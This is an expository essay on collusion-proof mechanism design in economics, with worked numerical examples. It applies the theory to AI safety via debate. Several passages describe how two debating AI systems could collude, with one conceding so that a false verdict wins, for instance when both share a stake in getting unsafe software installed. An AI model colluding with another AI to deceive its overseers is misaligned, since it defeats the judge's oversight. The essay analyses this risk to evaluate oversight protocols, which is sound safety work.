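# Collusion-proof and collusion-resistant mechanisms, and which of the two a debate protocol can claim to be

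## Mechanisms, side contracts and the debate game

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. An auctioneer may want to sell a painting to the bidder who values it most, but only the bidders know what they would pay, and each has a reason to understate it. The usual aim is to find rules under which every participant, acting alone, does best by telling the truth. Such rules can still fail if the participants make a side contract, a private agreement on what to report and what to pay one another.

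Debate, a method for supervising artificial intelligence, is open to the same failure. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, who may know much less than either of them. The judge learns something because the debaters are rivals, and they stop being rivals if they agree beforehand which of them will lose. A defender of a debate protocol can claim that it is collusion-proof, which means roughly that no side contract is worth signing, or make the weaker claim that it is collusion-resistant, which means that the debaters can collude but will lose more than they gain unless they have a large enough interest in a false verdict.

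### Principals, agents and mechanisms

A principal depends on other parties, called agents, to perform a task or provide information, and sets the terms on which they do so. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) gives the example of a client who leaves his defence to an advocate when only the advocate knows how difficult the case is. Economists call such private knowledge the agent's type. It causes trouble only when the agent's interests also conflict with the principal's. An advocate who wanted exactly what his client wants would report the difficulty honestly. If the advocate were selfish but had no private knowledge, the client could hold him to a contract that specified every step.

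A mechanism is the set of rules that turns the agents' messages into a decision and payments. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) surveys his work and describes a rule for deciding whether to build a bridge. Each resident of a town reports how much the bridge would be worth to him. The town builds it if the reports add up to more than the cost, and each resident then pays the cost minus the sum of everybody else's reports. Suppose the bridge costs 100, and the town's only two residents, Anna and Ben, value it at 60 and 50. If both report honestly, the town builds the bridge, Anna pays 50 and Ben pays 40. Each is better off by 10, and the town has to find the remaining 10 elsewhere.

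Anna cannot improve on this by lying, because her report affects whether the bridge is built but not what she pays if it is. If she reports 100 instead of 60, she still pays 50. If she reports 45, the total falls short of the cost and she loses her gain of 10. The individual incentive constraint requires that no agent can gain by falsifying his own report. The participation constraint requires that each agent does at least as well by taking part as by staying out. A flat charge of 55 each would cover the cost of the bridge but violate Ben's participation constraint, since the bridge is worth only 50 to him.

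Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, write out both constraints for any number of agents. In simplified notation, let u(r, t) be the expected payoff of an agent of type t who reports r while all the others report truthfully. The incentive constraint is then

u(t, t) ≥ u(r, t) for every true type t and every possible report r,

and the participation constraint is that u(t, t) is at least what type t would get without the mechanism. There is one such set of inequalities for each agent, and in every one of them a single report changes.

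Under the bridge rule, honesty is best for Anna whatever Ben does. Most mechanisms give a weaker guarantee, and economists then settle for a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best on average, given his beliefs about the others' types and actions. For example, a buyer wants a job done by one of two suppliers. Each supplier knows his own cost, but knows only that his rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The lower bid wins and the buyer pays that bid. In equilibrium a supplier with cost c bids (1 + c)/2, so a supplier whose cost is 0.4 bids 0.7. If his rival follows this strategy, a bid of b wins with probability 2 − 2b and earns b − 0.4 if it wins, so his expected profit is largest at b = 0.7.

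### Why the revelation principle covers only single deviations

According to the revelation principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also arise in a direct mechanism, in which each agent reports his type and reporting honestly is an equilibrium. A researcher who wants the best mechanism therefore needs to search only among the direct ones.

The two suppliers can illustrate the proof. Suppose the buyer hires a clerk to bid for the suppliers. Each supplier tells the clerk a cost, and the clerk submits the bid that a supplier with that cost would have made in equilibrium, for instance 0.7 for a reported cost of 0.4. If a supplier whose cost is 0.4 lied, the clerk would only submit a different bid that he could have made himself, and 0.7 was already his best choice. So he tells the truth, and the job goes to the same supplier at the same price as before.

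Each step of the argument assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, so the argument does not rule out two suppliers changing their reports together. If they could agree to bid 1 each in the original auction, they can also agree to tell the clerk that their costs are 1.

The bridge rule is open to the same kind of agreement, even though honesty is each resident's best choice whatever the other does. If Anna and Ben both report 100, each pays nothing, the town bears the whole cost, and their combined gain rises from 20 to 110. Each one's exaggeration lowers the other's bill but not their own. Laffont and Martimort's 1998 version of *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* credits Green and Laffont (1979) with the general result that mechanisms of this family do not withstand coalitions whose members share their information freely.

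The gap comes from an assumption about communication. *Collusion et information asymétrique* (Laffont 1997) points out that the standard approach implicitly lets the principal control who talks to whom, so that agents communicate perfectly with the principal and not at all with each other. In terms of contracts, *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort 1997) describes this as assuming either that agents cannot enforce agreements among themselves or that the principal can prevent such agreements at no cost. A principal who cannot count on either has to add coalition incentive constraints, under which a group gains nothing in total by misreporting together. The published *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort 2000) describes the outcomes that satisfy both the individual and the coalition constraints for two agents who benefit from a public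 good.

### What a side contract contains

A side contract specifies what the agents will report to the principal for each combination of true types and sets a schedule of side payments among them.

Che and Kim describe a side contract between two suppliers in an auction where the lower bidder wins and receives the higher of the two bids. If both suppliers bid honestly, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. Before the auction, however, the suppliers can hold a private auction in which each offers the other a sum for the right to bid unopposed. The supplier with the higher offer pays it and bids his true cost, while the other bids 1. In the equilibrium of the private auction, a supplier with cost c offers (1 − c)/3.

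Suppose the costs are 0.4 and 0.7. Without a side contract, the cheaper supplier gets the job at a price of 0.7 and earns 0.3, and the other earns nothing. With it, the cheaper supplier outbids the rival's 0.1 by offering 0.2, pays the rival that amount to stand aside, and does the job for 1. It keeps 0.4 after its costs and the side payment. Both suppliers gain, and the buyer pays 1 instead of 0.7. The side payment is essential because the second supplier would otherwise gain nothing by standing aside.

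### The rules of debate

In the simplest version of the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins, and might be instructed to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues propose training AI systems by having them play the game against copies of themselves.

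"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever damages the other's answer.

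The debate game depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and formal results about debate hold only under further conditions on the judge and the debaters. In mechanism design terms, the principal is whoever relies on the verdict, and the debaters are the agents. A debater's type is what it knows about the right answer. The mechanism consists of the speaking rules, the way the judge decides and the payments, which are rewards rather than money for a system in training.

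### A numerical example

In a simple debate game, two debaters argue a yes-or-no question, one defending each answer. Both know which answer is true, but the judge does not. The winner receives 10 and the loser 0. When both debaters try to win, the true side wins with probability 0.8, so the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for defending the truth and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for defending the falsehood. A debater may also concede, in which case the judge rules for the opponent. These numbers are made up for illustration.

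Neither debater has a reason to concede on its own, since the true side's expected payment would fall from 8 to 0 and the false side's from 2 to 0. If staying out of the debate pays nothing, both also prefer to take part. The payments add up to 10 whatever the verdict, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting 5 from each payment would make it zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. Even without collusion, the verdict is false one time in five, and any harm from collusion adds to that.

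Colluders may also have an outside stake in a false verdict, meaning that they value it apart from the protocol's own payments. Suppose the question is whether a piece of software is safe to install, and the true answer is no. A debater that would benefit from the installation gains from a verdict of yes, whoever collects the 10. With such a stake, the debaters' full payoffs no longer add up to a constant. Irving and colleagues argue that agents that carry information from one debate to the next will still treat each debate separately in optimal play, because the games are zero-sum. That reasoning does not extend to debaters who share an outside stake.

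### Two claims and their names

A debate protocol is collusion-resistant if collusion benefits the colluders only when the outside stake exceeds some positive level. The collusion threshold is the largest stake at which collusion still does not benefit them. The term "collusion-resistant" does not come from Laffont and Martimort, who distinguish weakly from strongly collusion-proof mechanisms by the equilibria and beliefs a mechanism must withstand. Neither of their notions refers to a threshold.

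Other writers use both words differently. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) groups several relaxed standards under the heading of collusion-resistant mechanisms. One is t-truthfulness, under which no coalition of up to t members can profit, even if its members pay each other. Another is group strategyproofness, under which no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off. In *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015), a mechanism is collusion-proof if no coalition can raise its total utility by jointly misreporting, whatever the true types.

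Whether the protocol resists collusion can depend on the definition. Suppose the false side in the debate has an outside stake of 20. With honest play, the false side expects 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 and the true side expects 8, for a total of 14. If the true side concedes, the false side gets 30 and the true side gets nothing. The total more than doubles, so the protocol fails the 2015 definition. Without compensation, however, the true side is worse off, so the same concession does not violate group strategyproofness.

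Anyone who has to judge a claim of either kind should therefore put five questions to it.

1. Which coalition could form? Laffont and Martimort keep to two agents, which spares them the problem of smaller groups inside a larger one. More members can change the result. Laffont reports a finding of Jacques Crémer's that some rules of the same family as the bridge rule withstand coalitions of two, but none withstands coalitions of two and of three at once. In a debate the two debaters are the obvious coalition, but the judge or an outsider might join them.

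2. Which side payments can the members make? In the 1998 version of their paper, Laffont and Martimort require side payments to cancel out within the coalition, so that no money comes in from outside. If the colluders can compensate one another freely, only their total matters. If they cannot, a true-side debater who concedes gives up 8 and has no way to recover it.

3. Who knows what? The suppliers in the private auction did not know each other's costs, and Che and Kim treat this kind of ignorance as a transaction cost that the principal can exploit. Two debaters who both know the true answer do not face that cost.

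4. What is the stake? Laffont describes a model of Jean Tirole's in which a supervisor can take a bribe to hide what he has found out about an agent. To prevent this, the principal has to reward the supervisor with more than the largest bribe the agent would pay, after an allowance for the cost of making an illicit deal. The same calculation for a debate requires an estimate of what a false verdict is worth to the debaters, and the principal may have little to base it on.

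5. Who enforces the side contract? No court will uphold an illicit agreement. Laffont and Martimort nevertheless assume that the colluders can bind themselves, and they defend this as a shortcut for the repeated dealings through which collusion emerges in practice. The assumption gives the coalition the most it could ever achieve. A mechanism that passes under it is therefore also safe against colluders who can only partly trust each other, whereas a mechanism that fails may still hold up if real debaters have no means of keeping each other to the bargain.

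## Testing for collusion-proofness with the Laffont-Martimort model

In Laffont and Martimort's 2000 model, a government (the principal) decides how much of a public good to provide for two people (the agents). Each agent places either a high or a low value on a unit of the good, and only that agent knows which. Both benefit from whatever the government produces, and each pays it a tax, which may be negative. The government wants the agents to be well off, but other taxpayers have to cover any cost that the agents' taxes do not, and each unit of money raised from them costs society more than one unit.

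The agents' valuations may be correlated, as when two neighbours want a road for similar reasons. An agent who values the good highly then thinks it more likely that the other does too. The harm from collusion depends largely on how strong this correlation is.

In a made-up example, a unit of the good is worth 2 to a high type and 1 to a low type, and x units cost x²/2. Both agents are high types with probability 0.26, both are low types with probability 0.26, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.24. A high type therefore assigns probability 0.26/0.50 = 0.52 to the other agent being a high type, while a low type assigns it probability 0.24/0.50 = 0.48.

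The game runs in four stages.

1. Each agent learns his own valuation.
2. The principal proposes a mechanism. If either agent vetoes it, both get zero.
3. The side-contract designer, a third party who knows neither valuation, proposes a side contract. If either agent refuses it, they play the principal's mechanism without one.
4. If both accept, they report their types to the designer, who tells them what to report to the principal and enforces the side payments. The principal then produces the good and collects the taxes.

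The designer wants to maximize the two agents' total payoff and does not care about the government's budget. Laffont and Martimort introduce the designer because an agent who proposed a side contract himself might reveal his type through the proposal.

### What the principal can achieve without collusion

If the agents cannot collude, the principal does as well as if it knew their valuations. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, proved this kind of result for auctions where the bidders know something about each other that the seller does not.

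The quantity is efficient when the cost of another unit equals the sum of the two valuations. In the example, that is 4 units for two high types, 3 for a mixed pair and 2 for two low types. But a high type may claim to be a low type to pay less. If he does this while the other agent is truthful, he gets 0.52 × 3 + 0.48 × 2 = 2.52 units on average. Each unit is worth 1 more to him than to a low type, so if low types break even, he gains 2.52.

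The principal can remove this gain by attaching a bet to the report. An agent who reports a low valuation loses money if the other agent reports a high one and wins money if the other agent also reports a low one. A low type breaks even overall. A high type who reports a low valuation is 4 percentage points more likely to lose the bet than a low type, so for the bet to cost him 2.52 on average, the payoffs from winning and losing must differ by 2.52/0.04 = 63.

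The formulas in Laffont and Martimort's appendix attach a bet to both reports. They divide by a measure of correlation, which here is 0.26 × 0.26 − 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.01. For two high reports, each agent's tax is

[2 × (0.26 × 4 + 0.24 × 3) × 0.26 − 1 × (0.24 × 4 + 0.26 × 3) × 0.24] / 0.01 = 49.76.

The other taxes follow in the same way.

| Agent's report | Other agent's report | Units produced | Agent's tax | Payoff if both are truthful |
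|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | 49.76 | −41.76 |
| High | Low | 3 | −39.24 | 45.24 |
| Low | High | 3 | 35.76 | −32.76 |
| Low | Low | 2 | −28.24 | 30.24 |

Each type's payoff averages zero, so both are just willing to take part, and neither can gain by lying alone. The weaker the correlation, the larger the taxes have to be. With no correlation the method fails, because high and low types assign the same probabilities to the other agent's reports and no bet can separate them. The principal then has to leave high types a positive payoff, called an information rent, and produces less than the efficient quantity to keep that rent down. Without collusion, the best mechanism therefore changes abruptly when the correlation reaches zero.

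Economists have questioned how widely the extraction result applies. Amarante (2002), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, cites a proof by Jacques Robert that it fails if the agents are risk-averse or have limited liability (a cap on what they can lose). Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, accept that extraction is possible for almost all probability distributions over a fixed, finite number of types. They show, however, that this depends on the family of distributions being nonconvex, meaning that a mixture of two members need not itself be a member.

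### A side contract with a joint gain of 148

Two high types who report truthfully under these taxes each end up with −41.76. If both claim to be low types, each receives a subsidy of 28.24 and two units that are together worth 4 to him, for a total of 32.24. Each therefore gains 74 when both lie, for a joint gain of 148.

The agents can secure this without knowing each other's type. They could sign a side contract under which both always report a low valuation and no side payments are made. A high type then gets 32.24 and a low type 30.24, whereas truthful reporting would give each type zero on average, so both types accept. Neither has any reason to lie to the designer, because the contract's terms don't depend on what they say. The government pays out 56.48 every time, instead of collecting an average of 9.52 under truthful reporting.

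The figure of 148 depends on the appendix formulas, which leave every type indifferent between telling the truth and lying. If the principal dropped the bet on high reports and charged those agents what the good is worth to them, 8 or 6, the joint gain of two high types would fall to 64.48. But the principal cannot make the bet on low reports any smaller while producing the efficient quantities and leaving nobody a rent. Two low reports must therefore bring a low type at least 30.24, so agreeing always to report low is profitable under any mechanism of this kind.

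### The side-contract designer's problem

To test a mechanism, one solves the designer's problem and checks whether the best side contract is an empty one. Let φ be the side contract's reporting rule, and let y₁ and y₂ be the side payments to the two agents. With x for the quantity, t₁ and t₂ for the taxes and θ₁ and θ₂ for the true valuations, the designer chooses φ, y₁ and y₂ to maximise the expected value of

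(θ₁ + θ₂) x(φ) − t₁(φ) − t₂(φ).

Three constraints apply.

- **Incentives:** each type must do at least as well by telling the designer the truth as by claiming the other type.
- **Acceptance:** each type must do at least as well under the side contract as he would by refusing it and playing the principal's mechanism without one.
- **Balance:** y₁ + y₂ = 0 for every pair of types.

The acceptance constraint depends on what happens after a refusal. If one agent refuses the side contract, the other may infer something about the refuser's type and change his own report, which changes the payoff from refusing. The definition of weak collusion-proofness assumes that a refusal changes no one's beliefs. A mechanism is weakly collusion-proof if truthful reporting is an equilibrium, the empty side contract solves the designer's problem, and the agents accept that contract under this assumption.

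The taxes in the table fail this test because the contract to always report low satisfies all three constraints and raises the agents' expected total payoff from 0 to 62.48.

### Why weakly collusion-proof mechanisms are enough

Laffont and Martimort prove that a principal can use a weakly collusion-proof mechanism to reach any outcome that it can reach with a mechanism under which the agents collude. The principal therefore cannot do better by letting the agents collude and planning around it. Laffont and Martimort call this the weak collusion-proofness principle, and their proof extends the revelation principle from single agents to the pair.

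1. Take any mechanism G, and let S be the side contract that the designer offers and the agents accept. S is the designer's best choice, given what each type would get by refusing.

2. The principal can replace G with a new mechanism that does the designer's work. The agents report their types to the principal, which applies the reporting rule of S, feeds the result into G and adds the side payments to the taxes. Because the side payments balance, this costs it nothing. Each pair of types gets the same quantity and the same final payments as before.

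3. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, because S already satisfied the incentive constraints.

4. Suppose the designer could improve on the new mechanism with a further side contract R. Then, back when the principal offered G, the designer could have offered S and R combined. Every type would have accepted, since R leaves each of them at least as well off as S did and S was already better than refusing or as good. The total payoff would have been higher than under S alone, which contradicts the first step. So no such R exists, and the empty side contract is a best choice.

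5. An agent who refuses the empty side contract ends up reporting truthfully under the same mechanism with the same beliefs. He gains nothing by refusing, so he accepts.

The principle comes with two restrictions. Laffont and Martimort set aside equilibria in which each agent rejects every side contract only because he expects the other to do so. These equilibria always exist and would make any mechanism look collusion-proof. They also do not let the principal ask the agents which side contract they have signed. If the principal could ask, the side contract's designer could respond by instructing the agents to lie about the contract as well, the principal could then ask about those instructions, and so on without end. Laffont and Martimort avoid this regress by ruling out the first question, and they acknowledge that doing so is arbitrary and favours the colluders.

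### Coalition incentive constraints and virtual valuations

With two types per agent, there are three kinds of pair, and each can claim to be either of the other two, so Laffont counts six coalition incentive constraints. The two that matter most for the principal are that two high types must not gain by claiming that one of them is a low type, and that a mixed pair must not gain by claiming to be two low types.

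Let X and T be the quantity and the total tax from both agents, with HH, HL and LL for the three kinds of pair. If the colluders can verify each other's types, the two constraints in the example are

4 X(HH) − T(HH) ≥ 4 X(HL) − T(HL)

and

3 X(HL) − T(HL) ≥ 3 X(LL) − T(LL).

Under the taxes in the table, the first would require −83.52 to be at least 15.48, and the second would require 12.48 to be at least 62.48.

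If the colluders hide information from each other, the designer must also give them a reason to be truthful within the coalition. Suppose the designer wants a mixed pair to send reports that bring one more unit of the good. A high type can also get that unit by telling the designer that he is a low type, and he values it more than a real low type does. The designer must therefore pay him more when he admits to being a high type. Side payments balance, so this money has to come from the other agent, who may then refuse the contract.

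The designer therefore acts as if a low type valued the good less than he does. This lower figure is his virtual valuation. In a mixed pair it is

1 − ε × (0.26/0.24),

where the 1 in front is the low type's true valuation and ε is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that measures how hard it is to keep high types truthful inside the coalition. If ε is 0.5, the virtual valuation is about 0.46. The fraction compares the probability of two high types with that of a mixed pair, because the extra payments go to high types and the extra unit is of use only in mixed pairs. In a pair of two low types the virtual valuation is lower than the true one by a different amount. High types keep their true valuation, since nobody is tempted to pose as one.

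For colluders who hide information, the total of 3 in the second constraint becomes 2 plus the low type's virtual valuation. A mechanism is weakly collusion-proof if some value of ε satisfies all the constraints, although ε can be positive only if high types are exactly indifferent between telling the truth and lying. This gives the principal some freedom to choose a mechanism with a convenient ε in mind.

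### What it costs to prevent collusion

The cost depends on how strongly the valuations are correlated. Suppose each unit of public money costs society 1.25 units, so welfare is the agents' total payoff minus 1.25 times the government's deficit. Laffont and Martimort's formulas then give the following results for three sets of probabilities. The quantities are those of the best weakly collusion-proof mechanism for two high types, a mixed pair and two low types.

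| Probabilities (each matching pair; each mixed case) | Colluders' information | Quantities | Welfare without collusion | Welfare with collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25; 0.25 (independent) | Hidden or shared | 4, 2.80, 1.60 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 0.26; 0.24 (weak correlation) | Hidden or shared | 4, 2.79, 1.62 | 5.95 | 5.36 |
| 0.49; 0.01 (near-perfect correlation) | Hidden | 4, 0, 1.99 | 6.24 | 6.12 |
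| 0.49; 0.01 (near-perfect correlation) | Shared | 4, 1.65, 1.65 | 6.24 | 5.76 |

When valuations are independent, collusion does not reduce the principal's payoff. Each agent cares only about his average tax, so the principal can change how that tax varies with the other agent's report without affecting anyone's individual incentives. The principal uses this freedom to satisfy the coalition constraints. Laffont and Martimort compare the outcome to selling the mechanism to the side-contract designer, who then takes the cost of the good into account.

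When valuations are weakly correlated, the principal can no longer use the large bets of the extraction mechanism if she has to allow for collusion. Each agent pays 5.65 if both report high and 1.48 if both report low. If the reports differ, the agent who reports high pays 3.50 and the other 2.95. High types keep an average rent of 2.22, and the principal cuts the two lower quantities to limit it. Welfare is almost the same as with independent valuations, so the abrupt change at zero correlation disappears.

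Hiding information from each other does not weaken these colluders. A mixed pair that tells the truth gets 2.79 units instead of 1.62. A positive ε would make the pair value the extra output less, so it would be harder to keep the pair truthful. The principal therefore does best by setting ε to zero, where virtual and true valuations are equal.

When correlation is nearly perfect, mixed pairs are so rare that the principal loses little by producing nothing for them. If the colluders hide information from each other, the principal does produce nothing for a mixed pair, and charges its high type about 96. To stop the pair from escaping this by claiming to be two low types, the principal sets the taxes so that a low type loses a tiny amount when both report low and gains a little when the reports differ. A low type then joins the scheme only if his high-type partner compensates him. But 98 per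 cent of high types have a partner who is also a high type, so any such compensation tempts them to tell the designer that they are low types and collect it. Welfare approaches 6.12 as the low type's loss shrinks, but never reaches it.

Colluders who share their information do not have this problem. The principal would still like to produce less for a mixed pair than for two low types, but a mixed pair would then claim to be two low types. The principal therefore does best by treating the two cases alike, which economists call pooling. Each agent pays 1.65 for 1.65 units unless both report high. Two debaters who both know the right answer are in the same position as these colluders.

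Other settings give different results. Jeon (2005), in *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, studies two divisions of a firm that supply complementary inputs and have limited liability. Limited liability caps their losses, which already rules out full extraction. Jeon shows that if the divisions hide their costs from each other, collusion does no further harm, however their costs are correlated. When the correlation is strongly positive, for instance, a low-cost and a high-cost division would both like to claim high costs so that they can produce more. But the designer would have to pay the low-cost division more than the two gain to keep it truthful inside the coalition.

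*Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments* (Meng and Tian, 2014) studies a seller whose two buyers can resell goods to each other. The seller always loses something when buyers with correlated valuations collude, and resale can add to the loss. If the correlation is positive, the loss does not vanish even as the correlation approaches zero. Che and Kim, by contrast, find that the principal loses nothing to collusion in a broad class of cases with three or more agents.

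### Anonymous contracts

The result for independent valuations requires taxes that depend on who made which report. Laffont and Martimort already distinguished such non-anonymous contracts from anonymous ones in their 1997 paper. They later wrote that when valuations are uncorrelated, a principal that can use non-anonymous contracts can always prevent collusion at no cost.

In the example, suppose the valuations are independent and the principal has to charge both agents the same tax A whenever their reports differ. Let B be the tax each pays when both report low. If the principal wants to produce 4, 2.80 and 1.60 units and leave high types no more rent than necessary, the tax for two high reports has to be B + 4.8. Two high types will then report truthfully only if A exceeds B by at least 2.4, since otherwise they would claim that one of them is low. A mixed pair will report truthfully only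 if A exceeds B by at most 1.8, since otherwise it would claim to be two low types. No pair of taxes satisfies both conditions, so the principal has to leave a larger rent or change the quantities.

Charging the two agents 3.55 and 2.95 when their reports differ solves the problem, because the charge for a low report is then no longer tied to the charge for a high one. A principal may not always be able to set charges this way. *Collusion and Delegation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) traces anonymity to limits on communication between the agents and the principal. In its model of a firm, collusion can do harm only when communication is limited in this way.

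Anonymity also undermines the weak collusion-proofness principle. In the second step of the proof, the principal takes over the agents' side payments. These normally go from one agent to the other, so a principal that has to charge both agents the same cannot copy them. Laffont concedes that his earlier paper with Martimort on public goods had no good reason to look only at collusion-proof mechanisms, because it considered only anonymous ones.

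### Strong collusion-proofness and ratifiability

A weakly collusion-proof mechanism may have equilibria other than the truthful one. Strong collusion-proofness requires truthful play under the empty side contract to be the only equilibrium outcome. Laffont and Martimort show that their best mechanism for weakly correlated valuations does not meet this requirement.

In the example, a high type earns 2.22 on average under that mechanism whether he reports truthfully or claims to be a low type, provided that the other agent is truthful. If the first agent always reports a low valuation, the second agent still prefers to tell the truth, since as a high type he gets 2.07 by doing so and 1.77 by claiming to be a low type. So there is an equilibrium in which the first agent always reports a low valuation and the second is truthful, and another with the roles reversed. Both agents can also reject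 the empty side contract and then play either of these equilibria, so the mechanism is not strongly collusion-proof.

Laffont and Martimort do not consider this a serious problem, because the agents' total payoff is the same in all three equilibria. They assume that indifferent agents choose the equilibrium that the principal prefers. The assumption matters a good deal to the principal, since welfare in the example falls from 5.36 to 4.84 if one agent always reports a low valuation.

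The mechanism does pass a different test, which concerns what players infer from a refusal. In *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, Cramton and Palfrey (1990) have the players vote on a mechanism before playing it, so the others may learn something about a player who vetoes it. Their inference must be credible, meaning that the types they suspect of the veto are those who would gain from it given that suspicion. A mechanism is strongly ratifiable if no type can do better by casting a veto that the others interpret this way than by playing truthfully.

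Suppose the first agent vetoes truthful play. If the second agent concludes that the first is more likely than before to be a high type, he reports a low valuation whatever his own type. A high type who vetoes then gets 2.07 instead of 2.22, so he would not veto. If the second agent concludes that the first is a low type, a low type who vetoes gets zero, the same as without the veto. A low type could gain only by passing for a high type, which would bring him 0.15, but the second agent has no reason to believe that a high type would veto.

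## Testing against stronger coalitions

Weak collusion-proofness protects the principal against one kind of coalition, which seeks the largest total payoff, cannot reallocate the goods its members receive, does not punish an agent who refuses the side contract, and forms only after both agents have joined the principal's mechanism.

Real colluders may not fit this description. One member may run the coalition for his own benefit, buyers may resell goods to each other, a ringleader may punish anyone who refuses to collude, and the agents may decide together whether to join the mechanism.

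### Robust collusion-proofness

Che and Kim call a mechanism robustly collusion-proof if every feasible manipulation leaves the principal with the same expected payoff. In a manipulation, agents can combine false reports, side payments that sum to zero, and reallocation among themselves of what the principal assigned them, as long as reallocating doesn't change the decision's value to the principal. A manipulation is feasible if each agent is willing to tell the coalition the truth and expects to get at least as much as he would without colluding.

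Che and Kim's coalition can push a member down to what he would have had without dealing with the principal, whereas Laffont and Martimort's acceptance constraint gave agents more protection. Che and Kim's definition therefore covers side contracts that favour one member at another's expense, and the principal doesn't need to know whom the coalition favours.

Collusion may still occur under a robustly collusion-proof mechanism, but it does not harm the principal. Such a mechanism is also weakly collusion-proof if no other mechanism gives the principal the same payoff and produces a larger total surplus. It need not be strongly collusion-proof, because the definition of robust collusion-proofness leaves out beliefs so extreme that an agent would accept less than he could get without a contract.

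### A fixed price of 2/3

When the two suppliers with costs between 0 and 1 collude, the buyer pays 1 instead of an average of 2/3. Che and Kim change the payments so that the buyer pays 2/3 to the losing bidder, who acts as a prime contractor and pays the winner the amount of the winning bid. The lower bidder still does the job.

In equilibrium a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3. To see why, suppose he bids as if his cost were r. He wins with probability 1 − r and then earns 1/2 + r/3 − c. If he loses to a rival with cost s, he keeps 2/3 − (1/2 + s/3). His expected profit is therefore

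(1 − r)(1/2 + r/3 − c) + r(1 − r)/6.

This expression has slope c − r in r, so it is largest when r = c. The profit is then (1 − c)²/2, the same as in the original auction without collusion, so he is just as willing to take part.

With costs of 0.4 and 0.7, the suppliers bid 0.633 and 0.733. The cheaper one does the job for 0.633 and earns 0.233, while the other keeps the remaining 0.033 of the buyer's 2/3. Together they earn 0.267, which is 2/3 minus the cost of the job. They could raise this total only by giving the job to a cheaper supplier, and the auction already picks the cheapest. If the losing supplier bids 1, as he did in the old side contract, nothing changes. The buyer could get the same result by hiring a consortium of the two suppliers for a fixed 2/3.

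### Selling the decision to the agents

Che and Kim's Theorem 1 extends the method to any mechanism in which the agents' types are independent. Let v be the decision's value to the principal and ρ her expected payoff when nobody colludes. The new payments to the agents have two properties.

- **Same averages:** for every report an agent could make, his average payment over the other agents' types is the same as before, so his individual incentives do not change.
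- **Constant surplus:** for every combination of reports, the payments to all the agents add up to v − ρ.

The principal keeps v − (v − ρ) = ρ whatever the agents report. Side payments cancel out and reallocation leaves v unchanged, so neither can change this amount.

With two agents, each can receive half of v plus a correction that depends on his own report and restores his original average payment. From each agent's payment, the principal subtracts the other agent's correction and a constant, so the corrections cancel in the total. Because types are independent, an agent's own type does not change the correction he expects for the other, so subtracting it does not affect his incentives.

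The method also works when the principal's best decision is inefficient, as in an example from *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008). A seller has one item and two buyers, whose valuations are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her best mechanism earns her 5/12 on average and gives the item to the buyer with the higher valuation, but only if that valuation exceeds 1/2. Under the fixed-fee version, she charges the two buyers a total of 5/12 whatever happens and lets them bid for the item by paying each other.

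The buyers now want to allocate the item every time. It would be worth 2/3 on average to the buyer who gets it, which leaves 1/4 after the fee. But a coalition whose members hide their valuations has to pay information rents, just as the seller would. To keep everyone truthful, a buyer with valuation s must expect a gain of s²/2, or 1/3 on average for the two together, so the coalition is short by 1/12. If it withholds the item when both valuations are below 1/2, it has 7/12 − 5/12 = 1/6 left after the fee, which exactly covers the rents under that rule.

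Buyers who knew each other's valuations would owe no rents and could allocate the item every time. The seller would still collect 5/12, because her payoff does not depend on anything the buyers do after joining.

### Where the method stops working

The principal's value must depend only on the decision, not on anything that only the agents know. This condition holds for a buyer who needs a job done, but not for someone who asks two debaters whether a piece of software is safe to install, because the value of a "yes" depends on whether the software is safe. She cannot pay the debaters the value of the verdict minus a constant if she cannot tell what the verdict is worth.

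The government in Laffont and Martimort's model does not meet the condition either, because it cares about the agents' welfare. Che and Kim report that, for such a principal, the method still works for the mechanism that would be best if the agents could not collude, but only by the weak standard.

The agents must also be risk-neutral and able to pay. If the two suppliers have costs of 0.8 and 0.9, the winner does the job for 0.767 and loses 0.033. The other supplier receives 2/3, pays out 0.767 and loses 0.1. A risk-averse supplier would want compensation for the risk of such losses, and a supplier without cash could not cover them.

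#### Correlated types

If types are correlated, an agent's expectations about the others depend on his true type. The new payments must then reproduce his old average payment for every combination of true type and report, and still add up to v − ρ.

With two agents and two types each, there are 12 equations for 8 payments. The first agent's four equations determine his four payments. The constant surplus then determines the second agent's payments, so his four equations generally do not hold. Independent types avoid this problem because an agent's equations are the same for each of his true types.

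Extra agents help because the number of payments grows faster than the number of equations. With two agents who have two types each and a third who has three types, there are 36 payments and 29 equations. But having more payments than equations does not guarantee a solution. With three agents who have two types each, there are 24 payments and 20 equations, and in general no solution exists.

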